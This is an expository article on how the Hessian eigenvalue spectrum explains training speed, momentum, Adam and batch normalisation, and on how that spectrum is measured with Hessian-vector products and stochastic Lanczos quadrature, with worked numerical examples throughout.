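# What the Hessian spectrum explains about training speed, batch normalisation and optimisers

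## Curvature and the speed of gradient descent

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some networks need far more adjustments than others to reach the same fit, and size alone does not explain the difference. Researchers have long looked for the reason in curvature, which is how sharply the network's error bends as the parameters change. The Hessian is the matrix that records this curvature, and researchers have used its eigenvalues to explain why several standard techniques work, including batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser.

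*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) compared two 34-layer image classifiers with the same number of parameters and almost the same computing cost. One was a plain network. The other, a residual network or ResNet, had shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The ResNet reached 25.03% error on held-out images, against 28.54% for the plain network. The plain network also had higher error on its training images than an 18-layer plain network, although it could in principle have copied the shallower network and passed the signal unchanged through the extra layers. The researchers checked that gradients had not vanished in the plain network. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the cause open.

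Much of the evidence on curvature comes from a handful of architectures and two image collections. VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), is a plain stack of 16 to 19 layers with small 3×3 filters. In a DenseNet, every layer within a block receives the outputs of all the layers before it. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, uses attention, which lets each position in a text draw on other positions. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and the version of ImageNet that He and colleagues used has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

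### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number for how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ fits its training examples. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

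The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) call it "often the most consequential optimization hyperparameter in practice" in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists. Computing the gradient over every training example at each step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample. He and colleagues used samples of 256 images in their ImageNet runs.

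A function of one variable has one second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. With $n$ parameters there are $n \times n$ of them, because moving any one parameter can change the slope with respect to any other. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of these second derivatives. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $q$ that $H$ only scales, so that $Hq = \lambda q$, and the scaling factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A small move along $q$ changes the gradient only along $q$, at the rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large and positive, the loss curves sharply upwards in that direction. If it is near zero, the loss barely curves, and if it is negative, the loss curves downwards.

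The Hessian is symmetric, so it has $n$ orthogonal eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is called the sharpness, and the smallest is $\lambda_n$. The eigenvalues together form the spectrum.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic

Suppose the loss is exactly a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at $\theta^*$:

$$L(\theta) = L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*).$$

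The gradient is then $H(\theta - \theta^*)$. Write $e_t = \theta_t - \theta^*$ for the error after $t$ steps, and the update becomes $e_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)e_t$. Now split the error into its components along the eigenvectors, with $c_i$ for the component along eigenvector $i$. Since $H$ multiplies each component by its own eigenvalue, the components never mix:

$$c_i(t+1) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)\,c_i(t), \qquad c_i(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\,c_i(0).$$

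The factor $1 - \eta\lambda_i$ determines how fast gradient descent reduces the error along the $i$-th eigenvector of a quadratic. If $\eta\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly, and if it is exactly 1, the error vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it than before. Above 2, each step ends further away, and the error grows without limit. Gradient descent therefore converges only if the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is below $2/\eta$, which is called the stability threshold.

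On a quadratic bowl whose Hessian has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 0.02. At 0.021, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −1.1, so the error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. At $\eta = 0.01$, the first step removes the error in the steepest direction. Each step multiplies the error in the second direction by 0.99, so cutting it to 1% takes about 460 steps. In the third direction the factor is 0.9999, and the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps.

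The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress in the flattest direction. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$, direction $i$ needs roughly $4.6\,\lambda_1/\lambda_i$ steps, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. The worst ratio, $\kappa = \lambda_1/\lambda_n$, is the condition number, here 10,000. Tuning the learning rate hardly helps. Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best constant value, $2/(\lambda_1 + \lambda_n)$, which only reduces the 46,000 steps to about 23,000.

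It is easy to slide from here to the claim that a large $\lambda_1$ makes training slow. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, call that an "incomplete explanation", because $\lambda_1$ has to be large compared with the rest of the spectrum. Two changes to the example make the difference plain:

| Eigenvalues | Learning rate | Steps, second direction | Steps, third direction |
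|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.01 | 0.01 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 10, 1, 0.01 | 0.1 | 44 | 4,600 |
| 10, 0.1, 0.001 | 0.1 | 460 | 46,000 |

Lowering only the top eigenvalue to 10 makes training ten times faster, because the learning rate can rise to 0.1, which speeds up progress in the other directions. Lowering all three eigenvalues by the same factor does not speed up training. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 has this effect, since it only changes the units of the loss. Sharpness therefore sets the largest usable learning rate, but on its own it is a poor predictor of training time. Ghorbani and colleagues also found this in practice, with two nearly identical networks that had about equal top eigenvalues but trained at very different speeds.

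But a slow direction matters only if reducing the error in it would lower the loss appreciably. Direction $i$ contributes $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i c_i^2$ to the loss. If all three errors in the first bowl start at 1, the loss falls from about 50.5 to about 0.005 in 460 steps, and the remaining 45,000 or so steps only reduce that 0.005. If the error in the flat direction starts at 100, that direction alone contributes 50 to the loss, and the long wait is unavoidable. The spectrum alone does not show which case a real network resembles.

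### Momentum

Momentum is the oldest of the common remedies. The optimiser keeps a running velocity $v$ and moves along it instead of along the latest gradient:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_{t+1}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1; He and colleagues used 0.9. In a flat direction, successive gradients point the same way and the velocity builds up. In a steep direction where the steps overshoot, successive gradients have opposite signs and largely cancel. The stability threshold also rises, from $2/\eta$ to $(2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, which is $3.8/\eta$ at $\beta = 0.9$.

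Momentum speeds up training a lot on a badly conditioned quadratic. With the best settings, each step in the long run multiplies the error by $(\sqrt{\kappa}-1)/(\sqrt{\kappa}+1)$, compared with $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ for plain gradient descent. For the bowl with $\kappa = 10{,}000$, the error shrinks by about 2% per step instead of 0.02%, so training takes a few hundred steps instead of 23,000. But the best settings depend on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_n$, which nobody training a network knows in advance. Distill's advice is to set $\beta$ close to 1 and then find the highest learning rate that still converges.

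### Preconditioners and Adam

Unlike momentum, a preconditioner changes the shape of the bowl. It is a matrix $P$ that rescales the gradient before each step, giving the update $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P \nabla L(\theta_t)$. On the quadratic, the error then follows $e_{t+1} = (I - \eta P H)e_t$, so the eigenvalues of $PH$, rather than those of $H$, determine how fast it shrinks. The ideal choice is $P = H^{-1}$, which with $\eta = 1$ gives Newton's method. Every eigenvalue of $PH$ is then 1, and a single step reaches the minimum.

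Using the full inverse Hessian as the preconditioner $P$ is impractical for large networks. Even the small 32-layer ResNet that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with about 460,000 parameters, has a Hessian with some 210 billion entries. Most practical optimisers use a diagonal $P$ instead, which gives each parameter its own learning rate. In the three-eigenvalue bowl, if each eigenvector lines up with one parameter, learning rates in the proportion 0.01 to 1 to 100 make all three directions converge at the same rate.

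If the eigenvectors point across the parameters, a diagonal $P$ can do much less. Take two parameters and the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-parameter Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1, and eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes, has the same curvature, 50.5, along both parameters. Dividing each parameter's gradient by its own curvature therefore leaves the condition number at 100. Lavie and colleagues give this weakness of diagonal methods as one reason for the current interest in optimisers such as Shampoo and Muon, which rescale the gradient with full matrices.

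Adam, the best-known diagonal method, comes from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

with all operations carried out parameter by parameter. Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, which acts as momentum, and $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, and the hats mark a correction for that. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$ and decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, so the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) separately, is a very common default for large models.

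Adam's formula contains no second derivatives, but its steps still tend to depend on curvature. On a quadratic whose eigenvectors line up with the parameters, the gradient for parameter $i$ is $\lambda_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the error in that parameter. Directions of high curvature therefore tend to produce large gradients, and Adam shortens its steps wherever gradients have been large. The match is loose because a gradient can also be large when $c_i$ is large or when the mini-batch estimate is noisy. Kingma and Ba describe $\hat v_t$ as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is related to the Hessian and built from products of gradients. They call Adam's rescaling more conservative than one that uses this matrix in full, because Adam divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ rather than $\hat v_t$. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, multiplying the loss by ten multiplies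 both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by ten, so the step stays exactly the same, whereas plain gradient descent would need a learning rate ten times smaller.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation (BN) acts on the network instead of the optimiser. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added it to a strong image classifier and reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed the speedup to steadier inputs for each layer. BN treats each feature separately, where a feature is one of the numbers a layer computes for every example. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the values of one feature across a mini-batch of $m$ examples.

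1. Compute the batch mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$.
2. Compute the batch variance, $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$.
3. Recentre and rescale each value: $\hat x_i = (x_i - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, again with a tiny $\varepsilon$ for safety.
4. Apply a learned scale and shift: $y_i = \gamma \hat x_i + b$.

If the four values in a batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5, the variance is 5, and the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $b$ along with the other parameters, so the network can undo the normalisation where that helps. The output for one image depends on which other images share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy accept this dependence during training and remove it afterwards by using fixed means and variances from the training data.

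*Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) shows how recentring inputs can affect curvature, using a single linear unit with a squared-error loss. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the average product of inputs $i$ and $j$. Suppose there are $N$ independent inputs, each with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and plenty of training examples. One eigenvalue is then $Nm^2 + v$ and all the others equal $v$. With 1,000 inputs of mean 1 and variance 1, one eigenvalue is 1,001 and the other 999 are 1. Subtracting the mean from every input reduces the large eigenvalue to 1, so the condition number falls from 1,001 to 1.

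The calculation is exact for one linear unit, but for networks with several layers Le Cun and colleagues had only a heuristic argument, in which each neuron minimises its own local error. On that basis they proposed recentring the hidden features with a running average, which is close to the first half of BN, about 25 years before BN. Whether BN speeds up deep networks for the same reason has to be tested by experiment.

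### Why a network is not a quadratic

The derivation makes two assumptions that fail in real training. The first is that the gradient is exact. A mini-batch gradient is noisy, so at a constant learning rate the error along each eigenvector stops shrinking at some level and fluctuates there. For small learning rates, the variance of these fluctuations is proportional to $\eta$, which is one reason practitioners lower the learning rate late in training. He et al. divided theirs by ten whenever the error stopped improving.

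The quadratic model's more serious failure is that its Hessian is the same everywhere, while a network's Hessian changes as the weights move. A network with two weights and output $w_1 w_2 x$ shows this. With a single training example $x = 1$ and target 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. Every pair of weights with product 1 fits perfectly, and at such a point the Hessian's eigenvalues are $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and 0. At $(1, 1)$ the sharpness is 2, and any learning rate below 1 is stable. At $(10, 0.1)$ the network computes the same function, but the sharpness is 100.01 and the learning rate must stay below about 0.02.

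When this small network starts at $(10, 0.11)$ with a learning rate of 0.03, the quadratic model predicts divergence. The loss rises at first, from 0.005 to more than 400 within nine steps. But these large steps also shrink $w_1$, and the run then settles at a perfect fit where the sharpness is about 6.4. Gradient descent on the local quadratic approximation becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and what the network does next depends on how the curvature changes during training. These changes can be large. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in a VGG network with BN trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps.

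The condition number does not carry over to networks either. In the two-weight example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 at every perfect fit, so the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_n$ is undefined there. At $(0, 0)$ the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the ratio is negative. To compare the conditioning of two networks, one has to choose another summary of the spectrum and state when in training it was measured.

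## How the spectrum is measured and what it looks like

The Hessian of a modern network is too large to write down. The 18-layer ResNet that Ghorbani and colleagues trained on ImageNet has more than 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has over 120 trillion entries, which would fill almost 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Standard methods for finding every eigenvalue would need on the order of $10^{21}$ operations. Researchers avoid both problems by computing only products of the Hessian with vectors, then working out its eigenvalues, or some summary of them, from the results.

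### Hessian-vector products

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, works backwards from the network's output to its input. Applying it a second time gives the product of the Hessian with any chosen vector $v$. The dot product $\nabla L(\theta)^\top v$ is a single number that depends on the parameters. Since $v$ itself does not depend on them, differentiating this number gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla L(\theta)^\top v\big) = Hv.$$

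Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994, and many people call it Pearlmutter's trick. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) say in *PyHessian* that the extra pass takes about as much computation as one more gradient.

For the two-weight network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the dot product of the gradient with $v = (0, 1)$ is the slope with respect to $w_2$, which is $(w_1w_2-1)w_1$. Differentiating it gives $(2w_1w_2 - 1,\ w_1^2)$. At the point $(10, 0.1)$ this equals $(1, 100)$, which is the second column of the Hessian there. Recovering the whole matrix this way takes one product per parameter, so it is practical only for very small networks.

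Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a cruder version that needs only two ordinary gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This is convenient when the parameters sit on many machines, and it let them measure language models with up to 100 billion parameters. If the step $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. With the best step size, they expect errors of order $10^{-5}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-2}$ with bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

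Exact differentiation can also miss curvature. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) averages $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - w)$ over normally distributed inputs $x$. For any single input, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is zero except at the kink, so automatic differentiation returns zero for the average too. But the average is a smooth curve whose true second derivative is about 0.4 at $w = 0$. The missing curvature comes from inputs that cross the kink as $w$ changes. A Hessian computed from training examples can therefore miss part of the curvature of the expected loss, however many examples are used. Arjevani's example has only one parameter, and it does not show how much curvature would be missed in a large classifier.

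### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along eigenvector $i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate, and $v^\top H v$ then gives the eigenvalue. The speed depends on the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues. If they are 10 and 1, each round shrinks the second component tenfold relative to the first, but if they are 10 and 9.5, the same reduction takes about 45 rounds.

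Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum at the start of training. Researchers can find the next eigenvalue by removing the direction already found and repeating the procedure. But Yao and colleagues point out that the top 20 eigenvalues may give little information about a network with millions of parameters.

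Hutchinson's method estimates the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues and also the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and computes $v^\top H v = \sum_{i,j} v_i v_j H_{ij}$. Each diagonal entry is multiplied by $v_i^2 = 1$, and the off-diagonal terms average to zero. For the earlier matrix with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give 200 and the other two sign patterns both give 2. The average is 101, the sum of the eigenvalues 100 and 1.

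The trace doesn't show how the eigenvalues are distributed. A single eigenvalue of 101 gives the same trace as 101 eigenvalues of 1, though training would go very differently in the two cases. Large positive and negative eigenvalues can also cancel.

### The Lanczos algorithm

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) estimates the whole spectral density. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) traces it to work by Bai, Fahey and Golub in 1996, long before it was used on neural networks.

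A random unit vector $v$ has a component $v^\top q_i$ along each of the eigenvectors $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of $H$. The squared components add up to 1, so they define a weighted version of the spectrum, with a spike of height $(v^\top q_i)^2$ at each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Averaged over random choices of $v$, every spike has height $1/n$, which gives the true density. As *Make the most of what you have* (2025) explains, SLQ approximates this average using only a few random vectors, and for each one it replaces the $n$ spikes with $m$ spikes, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

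The Lanczos algorithm computes those $m$ spikes:

1. Set $u_1 = v$ and $b_1 = 0$.
2. Compute $Hu_k$ with one Hessian-vector product, and record $a_k = u_k^\top H u_k$.
3. Subtract the parts that lie along the last two vectors: $r = Hu_k - a_k u_k - b_k u_{k-1}$.
4. Record the length of what remains, $b_{k+1} = \|r\|$, and set $u_{k+1} = r/b_{k+1}$. Return to step 2 until there are $m$ values of $a$.
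5. Build a small $m \times m$ matrix $T$ with the $a$ values on the diagonal and $b_2, \dots, b_m$ on either side of it. The eigenvalues of $T$ are the positions of the spikes. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of $T$ (scaled to length 1) is the height of the matching spike.

Suppose $H$ is a 4×4 diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 11, 1, 0 and 0, which is a toy version of one outlier and a bulk. Start from $u_1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Then $Hu_1 = (5.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and $a_1 = 3$. Subtracting $3u_1$ leaves $r = (4, -1, -1.5, -1.5)$, whose length is $b_2 = 4.64$. Dividing by that length gives $u_2 = (0.86, -0.22, -0.32, -0.32)$, and a second product gives $a_2 = 8.23$. The small matrix is

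$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4.64 \\ 4.64 & 8.23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Lanczos steps | Positions of the spikes | Heights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.94, 0.29 | 0.254, 0.746 |
| 3 | 11, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

After two products, the estimate puts about a quarter of the eigenvalues close to 11 and the rest near zero. The third step gives the exact answer because the matrix has only three distinct eigenvalues. In practice the starting vector is random, so the heights would vary from one draw to the next.

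The accuracy comes from a link with Gaussian quadrature, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum. The $m$ spikes reproduce the average of every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$ exactly, and no rule with $m$ spikes can guarantee a higher degree. In the example, the two spikes match the true spectrum's mean, 3, and its mean cube, 333.

In exact arithmetic the vectors $u_k$ are all perpendicular to one another, but in long runs rounding errors make them lose this property, and $T$ acquires ghosts, which are spurious copies of eigenvalues already found. In *HessFormer* (2025), Granziol and colleagues could not go beyond ten steps on a 70-billion-parameter language model for this reason. Storing all the vectors and making each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones again prevents ghosts, but it takes a lot of memory. Ghorbani and colleagues did this in their 2019 runs, and *A Defense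 of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes runs of 1,200 steps with the same precaution.

### Accuracy, cost and smoothing

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the Lanczos estimate on a network small enough for them to compute its eigenvalues exactly. The network had 15,910 parameters and a single hidden layer of 20 units, and was trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a given starting vector, 80 Lanczos steps were accurate to about $10^{-14}$, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. With 90 steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was 0.0012; it would be 2 if the curves did not overlap. With the same number of Hessian-vector products, an older method based on Chebyshev polynomials produced artefacts that hid almost all the detail of the spectrum.

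The test network is about 700 times smaller than the ResNet-18, so confidence in the larger measurements depends partly on theory. In *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) proved a bound on the average distance the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. For a matrix with 11 million rows, 121 steps and a single random vector almost always keep this distance below 10% of the full range of the spectrum. This gives little assurance about the outliers, because if nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero, an estimate that placed every eigenvalue at exactly zero would satisfy the same bound while missing all the outliers.

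Almost all the computing time goes to the Hessian-vector products, since each one passes over the whole training set. With ten GPUs, 90 steps took about an hour for a CIFAR-10 network. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet they took about 20 hours, roughly half the time needed to train the model, and for the 27-million-parameter Inception V3 about three days. These times are for one random vector at one point in training. One vector is usually enough to estimate the smoothed curve, because the random error shrinks as the number of parameters grows. But the height of a single isolated spike varies between draws by more than its own average, so SLQ is much better at locating an outlier than at counting the eigenvalues there.

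Every Hessian-vector product has to use the same matrix, so Ghorbani and colleagues removed all randomness from the computation, including the order of the images. Because of batch normalisation, they also defined the loss over fixed batches instead of single images.

The final step turns the spikes into a curve by replacing each one with a narrow bell curve of variance $\sigma^2$. Ghorbani and colleagues chose $\sigma^2 = 10^{-5}$, a width of about 0.003. A narrower bell would need more Lanczos steps for the same accuracy. Details finer than this width disappear from the plot, so a very slightly curved direction looks the same as an exactly flat one. On a quadratic, gradient descent takes ten times as many steps along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 as along one with eigenvalue 0.001, yet both eigenvalues look like zero. Slightly negative eigenvalues also look like zero, including the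 smallest one at the end of one CIFAR-10 run, which Ghorbani and colleagues estimated at about −0.0006. The plots therefore show the steep end of the spectrum well but the flat end badly, although the flat end determines how long gradient descent takes to finish.

### The bulk and the outliers

The first clear picture of the spectrum came from networks small enough to compute it exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained classifiers with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points in the plane. In every case two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and the extra parameters only added eigenvalues at or near zero. When they spread the clouds out until they overlapped, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than they had varied across 5,000 random starting points. Replacing MNIST images with random patterns, in a network of fixed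 shape, also changed the spectrum. They concluded that network size determines the bulk of the spectrum and the data determine the outliers.

A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, tested how the number of outliers depends on the data. They drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, gave each cluster its own class, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units. In their main experiment, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap was the same as the number of classes.

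Many spectra have roughly one outlier per class, but the count can depend heavily on the method used to separate outliers from the other eigenvalues. In their full set of runs, they used several methods. For a ReLU network with 20 classes, the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 4 outliers, while the largest ratio gave 21. For a network with the smoother tanh function and five classes, the same two methods gave 2 and 17.

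All these networks had a few thousand parameters at most. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Vardan Papyan called it "highly unclear" whether the pattern would survive in networks thousands of times larger. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), he found that it largely held for a VGG network with 28 million parameters, whose spectra on several ten-class datasets had a bulk around zero with ten outliers. Because SLQ counts isolated eigenvalues poorly, he first estimated the top ten with a method related to power iteration, then used Lanczos for the rest.

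Ghorbani and colleagues followed the spectrum through training. In a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the large negative eigenvalues present at the start had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues lay close to zero, leaving fewer than 46 of the network's 460,000 farther away. The outliers are visible only on a plot with a logarithmic scale. They also depended strongly on whether the network used batch normalisation.

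At the end of training, negative eigenvalues were tiny compared with the positive ones in the small experiments and on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. For the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, integrating $|\lambda|$ over the estimated density gave 0.434 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.449 for the positive ones. Integrating $\lambda^2$, which gives more weight to large eigenvalues, gave 0.025 and 0.036, compared with 0.025 and 0.179 on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier result was an artefact of tiny datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. The trace is also misleading on ImageNet, because the positive and negative parts nearly cancel, leaving about 2% of their combined size. Hutchinson's estimate of the trace would therefore make the loss look almost flat.

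Studies disagree about whether shortcut connections make the loss smoother. Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that all the eigenvalues moved towards zero, so the loss became flatter. Yao and colleagues removed them from ResNets with 20, 32 and 38 layers, also on CIFAR-10, and found a consistently higher trace, which suggests a sharper loss. The disagreement may come from different training recipes, or from the trace including hundreds of thousands of small eigenvalues that are hard to see in a density plot. A claim about how an architecture affects curvature therefore needs evidence from more than one network and more than one point in training.

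### The Gauss-Newton split

To see where outliers come from, it helps to divide the Hessian into two parts. A classifier turns an image into a list of scores $z = f(\theta)$, one per class, and the loss $\ell(z)$ compares the scores with the correct label. Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives, for a single example,

$$H = \underbrace{J^\top A\, J}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{c} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c}\, \nabla^2 f_c(\theta)}_{E}.$$

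Here $J$ contains the slopes of the scores with respect to the parameters, and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The full Hessian averages both terms over the training set. The Gauss-Newton term, $G$, is what the Hessian would be if the scores were linear in the parameters. The remainder, $E$, contains the curvature of the network. Each example's contribution to $E$ depends on $\partial\ell/\partial z$, which is close to zero when the network fits that example.

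Both terms are easy to see in the two-weight network, whose output for the single example is $w_1w_2$:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2 \\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = (w_1w_2 - 1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At any perfect fit, $E$ is zero and the single large eigenvalue, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, comes from $G$. At $(0, 0)$, $G$ is zero and the eigenvalues 1 and −1 come from $E$. For the usual losses, $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so every negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is due to $E$. This is consistent with the difference between datasets, because a network can fit nearly every CIFAR-10 training image, which makes $E$ small, while the ResNet-18 still made many errors on ImageNet.

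Sagun and colleagues (2017) used the split to explain the zeros in the spectrum. If $E$ is negligible and the network has one output, each example adds a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue, so $N$ examples can produce at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues. A network with $M > N$ parameters then has at least $M - N$ zero eigenvalues. If the examples within each class resemble one another, there are effectively only as many distinct matrices as classes, which suggests one outlier per class.

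The counting argument explains less in larger settings. With ten classes, each example can contribute at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can therefore contribute at most 450,000, so the argument guarantees zero eigenvalues for only about 2% of the ResNet-32's parameters. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it guarantees none. Arjevani makes the same objection more generally, noting that the large group of near-zero eigenvalues remains even when examples far outnumber parameters.

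Papyan tested the two terms by subtracting each one separately from the Hessian. In a VGG network trained on MNIST, removing $G$ eliminated the outliers, and removing $E$ shrank the bulk considerably. So although $E$ may be small, it accounts for much of the bulk.

### Class means

Papyan went on to trace the outliers in $G$ to averages over classes. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For image $i$ of class $c$, let $g_{i,c,c'}$ be the gradient that the loss would produce if the image's label were $c'$. Then

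$$G = \sum_{i,c,c'} w_{i,c,c'}\; g_{i,c,c'}\, g_{i,c,c'}^\top,$$

where the weight $w_{i,c,c'}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c'$ for that image, divided by the number of images.

The next step is to group these gradients. Averaging over the images of class $c$ and all the wrong labels gives a class mean $g_c$. Averaging over the images of class $c$ with one particular wrong label $c'$ gives a finer mean $g_{c,c'}$. Up to a small term for the correct labels, $G$ is then the sum of three matrices:

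$$G \approx \underbrace{\sum_c w_c\, g_c g_c^\top}_{\text{class means}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{pairs of classes}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{within}}}_{\text{spread within groups}}.$$

The weight $w_c$ is the sum of the weights in class $c$'s group. Each term of the first sum has one nonzero eigenvalue, $w_c\|g_c\|^2$, so $C$ classes with large means produce $C$ outliers. The matrix $G_{\text{cross}}$ produces a cluster of roughly $C^2$ smaller eigenvalues, often too faint to see on an ordinary plot, and $G_{\text{within}}$ produces the bulk of $G$. When Papyan removed each matrix in turn from the $G$ of a VGG network trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, the corresponding part of the spectrum disappeared.

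The class means have a simple structure. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight that links feature $j$ to unit $k$ is $h_j\delta_k$. Here $h$ is the list of features entering the layer, and $\delta$ is the backpropagated error, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each unit's input. The gradient for the whole layer is thus $h \otimes \delta$, the list of all products of a feature with an error. Papyan found that approximately the same holds for the averages:

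$$g_c \approx h_c \otimes \delta_c, \qquad \|g_c\|^2 \approx \|h_c\|^2\,\|\delta_c\|^2,$$

where $h_c$ and $\delta_c$ are the means of the features and errors over class $c$. An outlier is large when a class has a large average feature vector and a large average error. The class means also have a component in common, the mean over all classes, and Papyan attributes the largest outlier of all to it. The 1990 calculation by Le Cun and colleagues for inputs with a nonzero mean has the same form.

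His evidence for the product formula comes from networks with eight fully connected layers. He built an approximation of $G$ that pairs each class's features only with that class's errors, and compared it with a common approximation that mixes all the classes. The class-by-class version matched the outliers of the real $G$ much better in the deeper layers but no better in some early layers, so the formula is most reliable near the output.

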